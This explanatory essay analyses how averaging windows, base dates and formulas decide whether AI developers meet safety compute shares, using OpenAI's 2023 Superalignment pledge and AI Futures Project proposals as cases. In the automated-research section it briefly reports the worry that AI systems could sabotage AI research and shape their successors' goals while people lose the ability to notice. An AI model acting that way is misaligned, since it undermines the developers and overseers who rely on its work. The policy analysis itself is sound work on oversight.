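# Averaging Periods and Timing Rules for AI Safety Effort Requirements

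## What a safety effort requirement is and why it needs a time period

A safety effort requirement is a rule that requires an AI developer to devote at least a stated share of its resources to safety. The resource is usually compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, which developers measure in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). It can also be research labor, the time people spend designing and running experiments. These rules concern frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI pledged a 20 percent share in 2023, and researchers have since proposed that governments impose minimum shares.

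A requirement such as 20 percent of compute is incomplete without a time period. The share is calculated from the compute a developer used between two dates, and changing those dates can turn a pass into a fail.

### Where the compute and the labor go

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) sorts a frontier developer's compute into three uses. Serving customers means running finished models for paying users. Capability research is the attempt to build stronger models, through training runs and experiments with new methods. Safety research is the attempt to reduce the chance that the models do harm. All three use the same chips, so a chip-hour used for safety research neither earns revenue nor produces a stronger model.

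Gan's calculations assume a developer that gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The safety figure has some support. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) lists compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, and includes a snapshot of the company's own numbers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported that safety took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute in the week of July 13–20. The estimate relies on best-effort labels, and other weeks may differ.

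The split of compute between research and customers changes a lot from year to year. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, by Gan's reading of the registration statement for its share offering, paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The statement also describes Anthropic's compute as "a single, fungible pool". A developer with one pool can move chips from safety work to a training run in spring and back in autumn, which would be much harder if safety researchers had their own data center.

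Research labor divides along similar lines. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop, describes two main jobs at frontier companies. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve compute. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. People in either job can work on capabilities or safety, and many could do both in the same week, so a rule on labor would have to count hours or assign each person to one category. Outsiders can see very little of this. When the research group Epoch AI broke down the spending of three AI companies, it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses. The examples below use compute, but the arithmetic is the same for hours of work.

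### What a minimum share would require

The safety share is a fraction:

safety share = safety effort in the period ÷ all counted effort in the same period

The floor is the lowest safety share the rule allows. A developer complies if its safety share is at or above the floor.

"All counted effort" could mean research compute or total compute. Anthropic's 6 percent was a share of research compute only. If research took 60 percent of the company's total compute, the same safety work would be 3.6 percent of that total. The company would then meet a 5 percent floor based on research compute but miss one based on total compute.

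A safety floor alone lets the developer choose where the extra safety compute comes from. Gan's developer devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety, so a floor of 20 percent of all compute would require another 15 points. Taking them from customers would cut customers' compute by a third and leave the pace of capability research unchanged. Taking them from capability research would slow the arrival of stronger models, though by less than one might expect. In Gan's scenario, a period of rapid progress lasts 18 months at full speed, and halving the research share lengthens it by only 4.1 months, because compute keeps growing in the meantime and research slows less than proportionally when it loses chips.

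Some proposals remove that choice. In *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group known for its AI forecasts, suggests minimum shares of, for example, 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. The group would start the safety minimum at around 5 percent, low enough to do no harm if a company spent all of it on capability research disguised as safety research, and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want developers to log their chip-hours by type of work and publish the totals. In their illustration, capability research falls from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent under such a policy. The think tank IFP prefers to shift compute and talent toward safety, customers and new applications only after research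 automation crosses a threshold of severe risk.

These requirements all depend on someone being able to tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project expects that most research will mix the two and that a regulator will struggle to draw the line. It proposes making companies publish the code and results of everything they do with safety compute. A company would then gain little by hiding capability work there, because its competitors would benefit too. The rest of the argument about time periods assumes that research is labeled correctly, because the choice of period causes problems even then.

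### Twenty percent over what period?

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute every month and must give at least 20 percent of its compute to safety. From January to September it gives safety 5 units a month, and from October to December it gives 65 units a month. Over the year safety receives 45 + 195 = 240 units out of 1,200, which is exactly 20 percent.

Whether this developer has complied depends on the averaging window, the period over which the rule calculates the safety share and compares it with the floor. There are four basic options. A continuous rule applies the floor at every moment, which in practice means every day. A monthly, quarterly or annual rule applies it once to each month, quarter or year taken as a whole. Here is how the developer fares under each, assuming that it spreads its work evenly within each month:

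| Averaging window | Safety shares over the year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous (daily) | 5% on 273 days, 65% on 92 days | Fails on 273 days |
| Monthly | 5% in nine months, 65% in three | Fails in nine months |
| Quarterly | 5% in three quarters, 65% in one | Fails in three quarters |
| Annual | 20% | Passes |

The developer's conduct is the same in every row. So "20 percent" alone is not yet a rule, and two people who agree on the number may disagree completely about what they want a company to do.

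The shortfall at a given moment is the safety effort a developer would still owe if the floor had applied continuously. In this example it grows by 15 units a month and reaches 135 units at the end of September. Catch-up is extra safety effort that a developer makes later to cancel a shortfall. From October the developer runs 45 units a month above the floor, which brings the shortfall to zero on December 31. Compliance with an annual rule depends only on that final balance. If the developer finished a new model at the end of September, it built that model with a quarter of the safety effort that a continuous floor would have required, and made up the other 135 units after the model was finished.

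Shorter windows reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. A developer that gives safety 5, 5 and 50 units in the three months of each quarter passes every quarterly test but misses the floor in eight months of the year. A developer that gives all its compute to safety for six days of a thirty-day month and none on the other days still passes the monthly test.

The case for a long period is that safety work is uneven, with testing bunched before a release, and that a company needs time to produce reliable accounts. The case for a short period is that safety work does the most good while developers can still change the models they are building. Gan's model formalizes this second argument. In it, safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces the danger at every later date, so work done in January protects more of the year than the same amount of work done in October.

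### Automated AI research

Automated AI research is AI research and development done largely by AI systems. A human researcher thinks of an experiment, writes the code, waits for the run to finish, reads the results and decides what to try next. As this work is automated, AI systems take over more of these steps, and a company can run many copies of them at once, day and night. IFP separates two abilities that full automation would need: software engineering, to turn an idea into a working experiment, and "research taste", to pick the ideas worth trying.

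The last stage of this process is an AI system that designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) calls this recursive self-improvement and says the company had not reached it. A partial version already exists. Anthropic's September estimate was that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026). AI-driven work used about 12 percent of the company's research compute in the July week that EconoTimes described.

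Automating AI research matters for the averaging window mainly because it could speed up progress. The window is measured in months, but the safety rule exists because of what happens to the models in that time. If AI systems did enough of the research to make capabilities advance four times as fast, the nine lean months in the example would cover as much progress as three years did before. The developer would still pass its annual test, even though it might have trained several generations of models before doing any catch-up safety work.

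Those models would also have helped build one another. The AI Futures Project worries about AI systems becoming able to sabotage AI research and shape the next model's goals to match their own. A developer that neglects safety until October may by then be relying on systems it never properly examined to write the code for their successors, and perhaps to do the overdue safety research as well. Toner and colleagues raise the related but more ordinary worry that as AI systems take on more of the research, people understand less of it and have less time to notice a problem and step in.

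Automation also weakens rules that measure labor. If AI systems do most of the research, a count of human hours covers a shrinking part of it, and the effort that matters is recorded in the compute accounts instead.

How much this matters depends on how fast AI will progress, which is disputed. Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe were split between those who expected rapid progress toward very advanced systems and those who expected slower progress and an earlier plateau. IFP acknowledges that even full automation might only keep capabilities growing at their current rate. In that case, an annual window would be about as loose as it is today.

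### Minimum shares and the law

The main frontier AI laws require developers to report, assess risks and follow their own published plans, but on the available evidence they do not require a minimum share of compute or labor for safety. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a January 2026 summary of the California and European Union rules for the staff of AI companies, lists no such requirement. California's SB 53 covers developers that have used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, with stricter duties for those whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year. These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risk, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, by default every three months.

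The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes somewhat closer because it includes a duty about safety effort. Companies that sign it commit to "resource risk management teams appropriately", in Kodama and Chen's paraphrase, and to give the people who evaluate their models adequate compute, staff and time. But "appropriately" doesn't specify a fraction, and the summary mentions no measurement period. New York's RAISE Act, which Kodama and Chen describe as largely similar to the California law, doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027.

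US federal proposals were still in draft by the middle of the year. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes an OpenAI blueprint and a bipartisan draft bill, both from June, and a White House executive order. In September, six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and committed to monitor their models and submit to independent audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

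Kodama and Chen's summary is no substitute for the statutes, and it cannot cover laws passed after January. But later evidence is consistent with it, since the AI Futures Project in August and Gan in November both discuss minimum shares as something governments could adopt. Probably, then, no law in force in December 2026 sets a minimum share.

California's law could make a voluntary share binding, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to one million dollars per violation. If a company wrote a 20 percent safety share into its framework, the state could enforce it, and the fines would depend on the averaging window. The developer in the example would have broken a monthly promise nine times in a year, but would owe nothing under an annual one.

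## Check what existing pledges and proposals say about time

Enforcing a promised safety share requires knowing what the developer promised, and the best-known pledge shows how hard that can be to work out. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a research team called Superalignment to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, for systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), promised this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

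### The wording of the promise

Read strictly, OpenAI's pledge gives a percentage, a base and an end date. The base is the compute OpenAI had secured by July 5, 2023, the day of the announcement, so chips it bought or rented afterwards don't increase the total. The four years end in July 2027. The pledge doesn't set an amount for any single year or quarter, and it doesn't define "secured", which could cover only the chips OpenAI was already running, or also chips on order and cloud capacity under contract for later years.

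"Over the next four years" is ambiguous too. It most naturally describes when OpenAI would spend the compute, but it could also mean that OpenAI was counting capacity that suppliers had agreed to deliver through 2027. The announcement opens with a shorter version of the pledge, which sets four years as the deadline for solving the problem and gives no period for the 20 percent.

Journalists resolved this differently. The South China Morning Post dropped "to date" and wrote of the "compute power it has secured over the next four years", which readers could easily take to include future purchases. The Decoder wrote of 20 percent of "today's secured computing power", which is a fixed quantity.

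These two versions differ greatly when a company is growing. Suppose OpenAI used 100 units of compute in the first year and doubled its use every year after that (a growth rate invented for simplicity). Over four years it would use 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units. A fifth of that total is 300 units, while a fifth of the first year's compute is only 20 units, or 1.3 percent of the total. Gan points out that a constant share of growing compute is a growing amount. If the base is fixed, the amount stays the same as compute grows, so a promise that sounds like 20 percent can become a tiny share of what the company uses.

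### Three schedules for one promise

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. All spoke anonymously for fear of losing their jobs, vested equity, or both. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment, nor did Bob McGrew and Mira Murati, the two executives whom the sources connected with the decisions.

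One source added that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20 percent. The figure might have meant 20 percent a year for four years, or 5 percent a year for four years. It might also have meant 1 or 2 percent in each of the first three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

To compare these readings, let 100 units be the compute that the chips secured by July 2023 could deliver in one year. The last column runs to mid-May 2024, about ten and a half months into the pledge, and assumes that OpenAI spread each year's amount evenly.

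| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total | Due by mid-May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | about 17 |
| 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | about 4 |
| 1–2% a year, then the bulk | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 14–17 | 20 | about 1–2 |

The readings differ in size as well as timing, since 20 percent each year comes to four times as much compute as the other two. That difference depends on what the 100 units are. If they were the chips' whole four-year output, each year would supply 25 units, a fifth of that would be 5 units, and "20 percent each year" and "5 percent a year" would be the same promise. OpenAI's announcement doesn't make clear whether the base is a yearly flow or a one-off quantity. After the missing schedule, this is the most important gap in the wording.

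### Could an outsider have called it broken?

In May 2024 outsiders had no published figures for the team's compute, only the sources' account that it was nowhere near 20 percent. How much that account proves depends on how the pledge is read.

If the promise was 20 units a year, OpenAI was far behind and may have been unable to catch up without newer chips. Seven weeks remained in the first year, and the 2023 chips could deliver about 13 units in that time. If the team had used fewer than about 7 units before those seven weeks, it could not have reached 20 by July even with every one of those chips.

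On the 5 percent reading, the account doesn't show whether the team was on schedule, because "nowhere near 20" fits both a team that had received 2 units, which would have been behind schedule, and one that had received 6, which would have been ahead. On the back-loaded reading, a team with 2 units was on schedule, and its members had no grounds for complaint until 2026 at the earliest.

An even looser reading, and the one closest to the text, is that OpenAI promised 20 units in total, at any time before July 2027. With the 2023 chips alone, 20 units take 73 days of full use, so OpenAI could have given alignment nothing until late April 2027, then switched everything over and still kept its word. If its yearly compute had grown eightfold by then, nine days would be enough. Nobody would run a research program this way, but under this reading an outsider could not yet prove a breach even in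 December 2026, with seven months to go.

OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, according to Kahn, and researchers could request "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects that came up between budget meetings. The sources said that leadership routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests. The four-year promise covered about sixteen quarterly budgets but set no amount for each quarter, so the team had to argue for its share every time. The sources thought that Ilya Sutskever, the cofounder who led the team with Jan Leike, was the only member with enough standing to win those arguments. Sutskever stopped directing the team after November 2023, when he and other members of OpenAI's board voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman, who then returned.

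This is good evidence that the team was short of compute, but weak evidence of how short. The sources were close to the team and may have shared its grievances, and none gave a figure for the compute it received. They also disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, while one said it had been there from the start. Leike publicly supported their main point after resigning, writing that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

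### How the promise changed in the retelling

In July 2024, five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to Altman, asking whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to AI safety research. The letter omitted the pledge's base date and four-year period. Taken literally, it referred to a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, which in the doubling example is 300 units instead of 20. The senators also asked what percentage the company was giving to safety if it did not plan to keep the promise, but not over what period it was measuring that percentage.

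According to NDTV's summary, OpenAI replied that it was upholding the promise "over multiple years". Altman then posted on August 1 that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to "safety efforts across the entire company". That post has no base date or end date, and it describes a wider group of recipients than the announcement did.

The change of recipients affects what would count as a breach. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so the compute was never reserved for Superalignment alone. Fortune's evidence about that one team therefore cannot show what the whole company spent on the problem. But OpenAI also called the new team its main research bet on alignment in the same announcement, and said the team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current products safer. If "safety efforts across the entire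 company" includes those existing efforts, OpenAI could meet part of the promise with work it was already doing.

The pledge's history came up again in May 2026, when former OpenAI safety employee Rosie Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit over whether the company had abandoned its charitable mission, but no new numbers emerged. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Campbell said she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve the AGI Readiness team, where she worked, and disband Superalignment as well. Fortune's earlier date for the end of Superalignment is more likely to be right, since Kahn was writing within days of Leike's resignation. If Campbell's date were correct, the pledge would have run for about eighteen months, and the amounts due on the three readings would be 30 units, 7.5 units and between 1.5 and 3 units. The jury sided with Altman, as KTVU's *Federal jury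 verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported, but the suit concerned the company's mission, so the verdict doesn't show whether OpenAI kept its compute promise.

It would be a mistake to read OpenAI's more recent 20 percent figure as late delivery on its 2023 pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported OpenAI's estimate of how much compute its new monitoring uses. Monitoring a model uses compute continually, and the overhead is added to other work, so 20 units on top of 100 make up about 17 percent of the total of 120.

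### The 25 percent minimum

The AI Futures Project's proposal is much more detailed than OpenAI's sentence. It suggests minimums of 25 percent for safety and 70 percent for customers, both checked by auditors with extensive access inside the companies. A company could donate the safety compute to outside safety nonprofits instead of doing the research itself. Companies would also agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data, because otherwise they could use the compute reserved for customers to produce training material.

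The AI Futures Project does not specify an averaging window for either minimum or a date for raising the safety minimum from its starting level of about 5 percent. Instead, the government would adjust the shares as it measured how capable the models had become. The group recommends piloting a safety minimum of roughly 5 to 20 percent now. It is confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile by about the time AI can take over all of a company's software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone fall between 2027 and 2030.

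The missing window would matter even if companies met the customer minimum every month. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute a month, and the suggested shares of 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for safety and 5 percent for capability research are measured over a calendar year. It must give customers at least 840 units and safety at least 300, which leaves 60 for capability research. It could give customers 70 units every month, put the other 30 into capability research in January and February, and put those 30 into safety from March to December. This would meet the annual requirements, but for two months the company would run capability research at six times the intended rate, on models that its safety researchers had no compute to study. Under a monthly window, it would have missed the safety minimum by the end of January.

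Donations raise a smaller timing question. If a company donates a year's worth of chip-hours to a nonprofit in December, a rule has to specify whether they count in December or as the nonprofit uses them. Counting them in December would let a company meet its minimum for the whole year with a single donation.

The group calls its proposals tentative and says it spent less than a week on them. One could read "a minimum fraction of their compute" as a continuous duty. Auditors inside a company could in principle look at any day, but they would still need to know how many days to add up before declaring a violation.

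Other options in the same post specify time periods. One would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Another would cap the existential risk a company creates, for example at an average of roughly 1 percent per month. The group notes that early months would probably be less dangerous than later ones, so the ceiling for any single month would have to be higher than the average. The safety minimum also needs separate figures for the average and the worst month, but it has only one number.

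### The call for one third

The largest of these shares comes with the least detail about time. According to Gan's summary, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The summary gives no period, start date or end date.

"Budget" suggests a period, because organizations adopt budgets for a fixed time, usually a year for money and, at OpenAI, a quarter for compute. A rule that used the word without defining it would therefore have an annual period if it covered spending and perhaps a quarterly one if it covered compute.

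A budget is also a plan, so a company that allocates a third of its research money to safety in January has budgeted a third even if it has spent little of it by autumn. Even actual spending can be a poor guide to when the work happens. If a developer buys chips for its safety researchers in December, it spends the money in one month, but the researchers will use the chips for years. Counting chip-hours when researchers use them avoids this problem but leaves out salaries.

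The effect of a one-third requirement also depends on its base. In Gan's starting allocation, capability research takes 50 percent of the company's compute and safety takes 5 percent, so safety has about 9 percent of research compute. Raising that to a third without changing the research total would move about 13 points from capability research to safety. Safety would then have about 18 percent of all compute, which is less than the AI Futures Project's 25 percent. Safety research alone could get even less, because the third also covers "ethical use."

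### Five questions for any pledge

Readers can test a new pledge by asking when it starts, when it ends, how long each averaging window is, on what date the developer fixes the total, and what would count as a breach before the end. A pledge of a share of current compute needs no base date, but it should make clear that the total grows with the company.

| Question | OpenAI, 2023 | AI Futures Project, 2026 | One-third call, in Gan's summary |
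|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 5, 2023 | No date; pilots now | None |
| End | July 2027 | None | None |
| Averaging window | None within the four years | None | None; "budget" hints at a year |
| Total | Compute secured by July 5, 2023 | The company's compute, with no fixed date | AI research and development budgets |
| Breach before the end | Undefined | Auditors check, but over no stated period | Undefined |

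Other proposals address some of these gaps. Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures covers how to check what developers report, and another proposal ties a 25 percent share to a set capability score instead of a date.

The breach question is the easiest to overlook, because a pledge can have clear dates and a clear total and still be impossible to break until its last weeks. OpenAI could have answered all five questions in one sentence. On the 5 percent reading, it might have promised that alignment research would receive at least 1.25 units in every quarter from July 5, 2023 to July 4, 2027, where 100 units is the yearly output of the chips it held on the first day, and that any quarter below this would break the promise. Three full quarters had passed when OpenAI disbanded the team, and anyone could have checked each one if OpenAI had published the figures.

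## Choose the averaging formula

Even when a pledge has clear dates and a clear total, people can disagree about how to calculate the average unless the drafter specifies whether the averaging window is fixed or moves, and how to combine the months inside it. With a 20 percent floor and a twelve-month window, these choices can change the longest gap in safety work from about five months to more than nineteen.

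### Fixed or rolling, totals or shares

A fixed window has set start and end dates, such as a calendar year, after which the count restarts. A rolling window always covers the most recent period of a given length. With a rolling one-year window, the test on June 10 covers the 365 days up to June 10, and the test on June 11 drops the oldest of those days and adds the new one.

To combine the months, number them from 1 to n, and write s for the safety effort in a month and c for all counted effort in that month. There are two natural formulas:

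ratio of totals = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

mean of shares = (s₁/c₁ + s₂/c₂ + … + sₙ/cₙ) ÷ n

The ratio of totals is the safety share as defined at the start, calculated once for the whole window. The mean of shares is the average of the monthly safety shares. If a developer uses 100 units of compute in one month and 300 in the next, including 30 units for safety each month, the monthly shares are 30 and 10 percent. Their mean is 20 percent, but the ratio of totals is 60 ÷ 400, or 15 percent.

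The ratio of totals is an average of the monthly shares, weighted by each month's compute. The two formulas therefore agree when compute is the same every month, and differ more as compute becomes more uneven. A drafter who picks the mean of shares must also say whether it averages daily, weekly or monthly shares, because longer sub-periods move the result closer to the ratio of totals.

The AI Futures Project states its minimums as percentages of compute without choosing between the formulas, so we have to work out the consequences from the definitions. We calculated the gap lengths and late-year percentages below, and only the growth rates and compute splits come from published estimates.

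### The longest gap inside one window

Start with flat compute, where both formulas give the same answer. Let W be the length of the window, f the floor, and m the largest share of compute that the developer can give to safety at any one time. If the developer does no safety work for a stretch of length g, it has W − g left. The most safety effort it can fit into that time is m × (W − g), and the rule requires f × W. Setting the two equal gives the longest gap:

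g = (1 − f/m) × W

Under a 20 percent floor averaged over 12 months, a developer that can switch all its compute to safety (m = 100 percent) can go 9.6 months without safety work, then meet the floor by doing nothing else for 2.4 months. If it can switch only half its compute, it needs 4.8 months at that level, so the gap shrinks to 7.2 months.

If the floor is a share of all compute and the developer won't cut service to customers, a realistic m is roughly the share of compute that goes to research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts that share at about half for OpenAI in 2025. The customer figures that Gan drew from Anthropic's accounts suggest an m of up to roughly 73 percent in early 2026, which would allow a gap of 8.7 months.

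If the floor is a share of research compute only, m could in principle be 100 percent, because a developer could use all of its research compute for safety without taking any chips away from customers. In practice, m is probably lower in every case, because a safety team that has had no compute since winter is unlikely to have enough experiments ready to use half of a company's chips in October.

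The longest gap depends heavily on m, so the drafter can shorten it by limiting m. The AI Futures Project's 70 percent minimum for customers, if it applied every month, would leave at most 30 percent for safety. With a 25 percent floor over a year, the longest gap would then be (1 − 25/30) × 12, or two months. A rule without a customer minimum could have a similar effect by not counting any safety effort above 30 percent of a month's compute. For a 20 percent floor, that would cut the longest gap from 9.6 months to 4, but it would penalize a company that has a good reason to do a lot of safety work at once.

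### The gap that spans two years

With fixed windows, the limit applies to each window separately, so a developer can place two gaps back to back. Suppose the windows are calendar years, compute is flat and m is 100 percent. The developer does only safety work from January 1 to March 14 of the first year, which is 73 days, or exactly 20 percent of 365. It then does none until October 20 of the second year, when it returns to doing only safety work for the last 73 days of the year. Both years meet the requirement, but the developer has gone 584 days, or 19.2 months, without safety work. With m at 50 percent, the same approach produces a gap of 14.4 months.

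A rolling year rules this out. On January 1 of the second year, the first day of safety work drops out of the window, leaving 72 days out of 365, and the developer is in breach. By March 14 its safety share is zero. A gap in safety work fails the test on the day it exceeds (1 − f/m) × W, wherever it falls in the calendar.

However, the rolling window doesn't stop a developer from bunching its safety work. With flat compute, a developer can devote the same 73 consecutive days to safety every year and do none for the other 292, a gap of 9.6 months, and every 365-day window will still contain exactly 20 percent. The developer from the earlier example, with nine months at 5 percent and three at 65, would also pass a rolling test every day if it repeated that pattern each year. Under a rolling window, safety work stops counting after twelve months, and the developer must replace it as it drops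 out.

With flat compute, testing a rolling year four times a year gives most of the benefit of a rolling window. The longest gap is 9.6 months whether an auditor tests daily or at the end of each month. Testing only at the end of each quarter raises it to 10.2 months, because a developer can finish its 73 days on March 14, use them to pass the December test, and wait until January 18 to start the 73 days it needs for the test at the end of March. Testing every six months allows a gap of 13.2 months, and testing once a year allows 19.2, since a rolling year tested once a year is the same as a fixed year.

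A rolling window also needs a rule for its first year. When the law takes effect, the floor will not have applied during any of the previous twelve months, so a developer with a 5 percent share would be in breach immediately. The drafter could postpone the first test for a year, but this would allow one long gap at the start. Alternatively, the drafter could test only the months since the law took effect until twelve have passed. Early tests would then cover very short periods, and the first month would have to meet the floor by itself.

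### Growth makes late work cheap

So far this section has assumed that compute is flat, which is its least realistic assumption. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending isn't the same as processing capacity, and Gan calls Anthropic's rate "a fast case", but capacity has grown quickly too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. It also found that the capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023.

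A fourfold rise in a year is a doubling every six months. If compute runs at a rate of 1 at the start of the year, it runs at 2^(t/6) after t months. The compute used between month a and month b is proportional to 2^(b/6) − 2^(a/6). For the whole year that is 4 − 1 = 3, and for the last two months it is 4 − 2^(10/6), or about 0.825. The last sixth of the year therefore accounts for about 27.5 percent of the year's compute.

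A developer that has done no safety work for ten months can therefore reach 20 percent of the year's total by giving safety about 73 percent (20 ÷ 27.5) of its compute in November and December. This would be impossible with flat compute, because two months would contain only 16.7 percent of the year's compute. If the developer starts at the beginning of October, it has 39.1 percent of the year's compute left and needs to give safety only about 51 percent of that. Under a mean of shares, it would need to give safety 80 percent regardless of compute growth, because three months at 80 percent and nine at zero average 20 percent.

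The next table shows the late effort needed after a complete gap, for a fixed year and a 20 percent floor. It uses the growth rates estimated above and assumes, for simplicity, that a single developer's compute grows smoothly at each rate.

| Growth in compute over a year | Share needed in the last three months | Share needed in the last two months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | Impossible |
| 2.5 times (new capacity worldwide) | 59% | 85% |
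| 3 times (OpenAI's compute spending) | 56% | 80% |
| 4 times (Anthropic's compute spending) | 51% | 73% |
| Any rate, under a mean of shares | 80% | Impossible |

Growth of about 60 percent a year is enough to make a two-month finish possible under a ratio of totals, and every rate in the table is well above that.

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute in January. With a 20 percent floor, that month's use requires 20 units for safety. By December the developer uses 356 units a month, so the same 20 units take up only 5.6 percent of its monthly compute. A developer that wants to finish a model quickly therefore has a strong incentive to postpone the safety work. A rule for making up postponed work could require more units to account for this growth, but the plain ratio of totals doesn't.

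Real growth is less even than a smooth curve, which can make waiting even more advantageous. A developer that uses 100 units of compute a month through September, then opens a data center that raises its use to 400, will use 2,100 units in the year. It can meet a 20 percent annual floor by devoting 35 percent of its compute to safety in the last three months and none before then. Gan notes that Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before the chips are running. A company in that position knows roughly when its compute will increase, so it can plan to wait.

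Longer windows magnify the effect. If compute doubled every six months for four years, the last year would contain 75 percent of the total. A developer could do no safety work for three years and still meet a four-year, 20 percent floor by giving safety 27 percent of its compute in the fourth. A developer that could switch all its compute to safety could wait until the last two months, because at that pace the most recent 1.9 months account for about a fifth of all the compute it has ever used. Catching up would take that developer no more than 1.9 months, however long the window.

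Gan encountered the same problem with a cap on the services that customers may lose to safety research. In Gan's scenario, a cap of 11.5 percent measured over an 18-month period of rapid progress is the same absolute amount as 0.37 percent measured over five years. Because the total grows over time, a percentage cap means little unless the period is specified.

Growth can be even faster if the rule counts the work of AI agents instead of chips, as a labor rule might once AI systems do much of the research. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. That pace is unlikely to last a year, but if it lasted one quarter, 57 percent of the quarter's usage would fall in the final month. A developer could then do no safety work for two months and still meet a 20 percent floor on the quarter's total usage by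 devoting 35 percent of the third month's usage to safety. Under a mean of monthly shares, it would need 60 percent.

### A rolling window reverses the effect

A growing industry needs a mean of shares when averaging windows are fixed, but not when they are rolling.

Under a fixed year, a developer can go without safety work at first and make up for it later, when it has more chips. Under a rolling year, it must meet the requirement on the last day of that gap, before any catch-up. Only safety work from before the gap counts then, and the developer did that work with less compute. If compute doubles every six months and m is 100 percent, the developer needs 4.1 months of nothing but safety work to cover the remaining 7.9 months of the window. With flat compute, 2.4 months would cover the other 9.6 months.

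The table shows the longest possible stretch without safety work for each combination, assuming a 20 percent floor and a twelve-month window. Rolling windows are tested daily. In each pair of figures, the first is for m at 100 percent and the second is for m at 50 percent.

| Window | Flat compute, or a mean of shares at any growth rate | Ratio of totals, compute doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
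| Within one fixed year | 9.6 / 7.2 months | 10.6 / 8.9 months |
| Across two fixed years | 19.2 / 14.4 months | 18.5 / 14.1 months |
| Rolling year | 9.6 / 7.2 months | 7.9 / 5.2 months |

Suppose the developer that gives safety 5 percent of its compute for nine months and 65 percent for three doubles its total compute every six months. Under a ratio of totals, its safety share for the calendar year is 28 percent, well above the floor, but a rolling test at the end of September gives 13 percent. That test covers the previous October to December, when the developer gave safety 65 percent of a much smaller amount of compute, and the nine months at 5 percent, when it used far more.

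This strictness also burdens honest developers. A company that sits exactly at 20 percent, then opens a large new cluster and uses it only for training, falls below the floor as soon as the cluster starts up. To avoid this, it has to run safety work on the new chips immediately or build up a surplus beforehand. If a company's compute shrank, the rule would become looser, because safety work done when it had more compute would cover a longer gap. That is a minor worry at current growth rates, although the rule would be loosest for a company selling off chips to stay in business.

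Monthly testing loses a little of this benefit. If compute doubles every six months and m is 100 percent, a developer tested at the end of each month could lengthen its gap from 7.9 to about 8.5 months, which is still shorter than the gap any fixed year allows.

### Should every month count equally?

Besides affecting the length of the gap, the formulas reflect different views of what a developer owes. A ratio of totals requires the developer to spend a fifth of its resources on safety, so a busy month matters more because it uses more of them. A mean of shares requires it to give safety a fifth of its attention in a typical month, however many chips it had.

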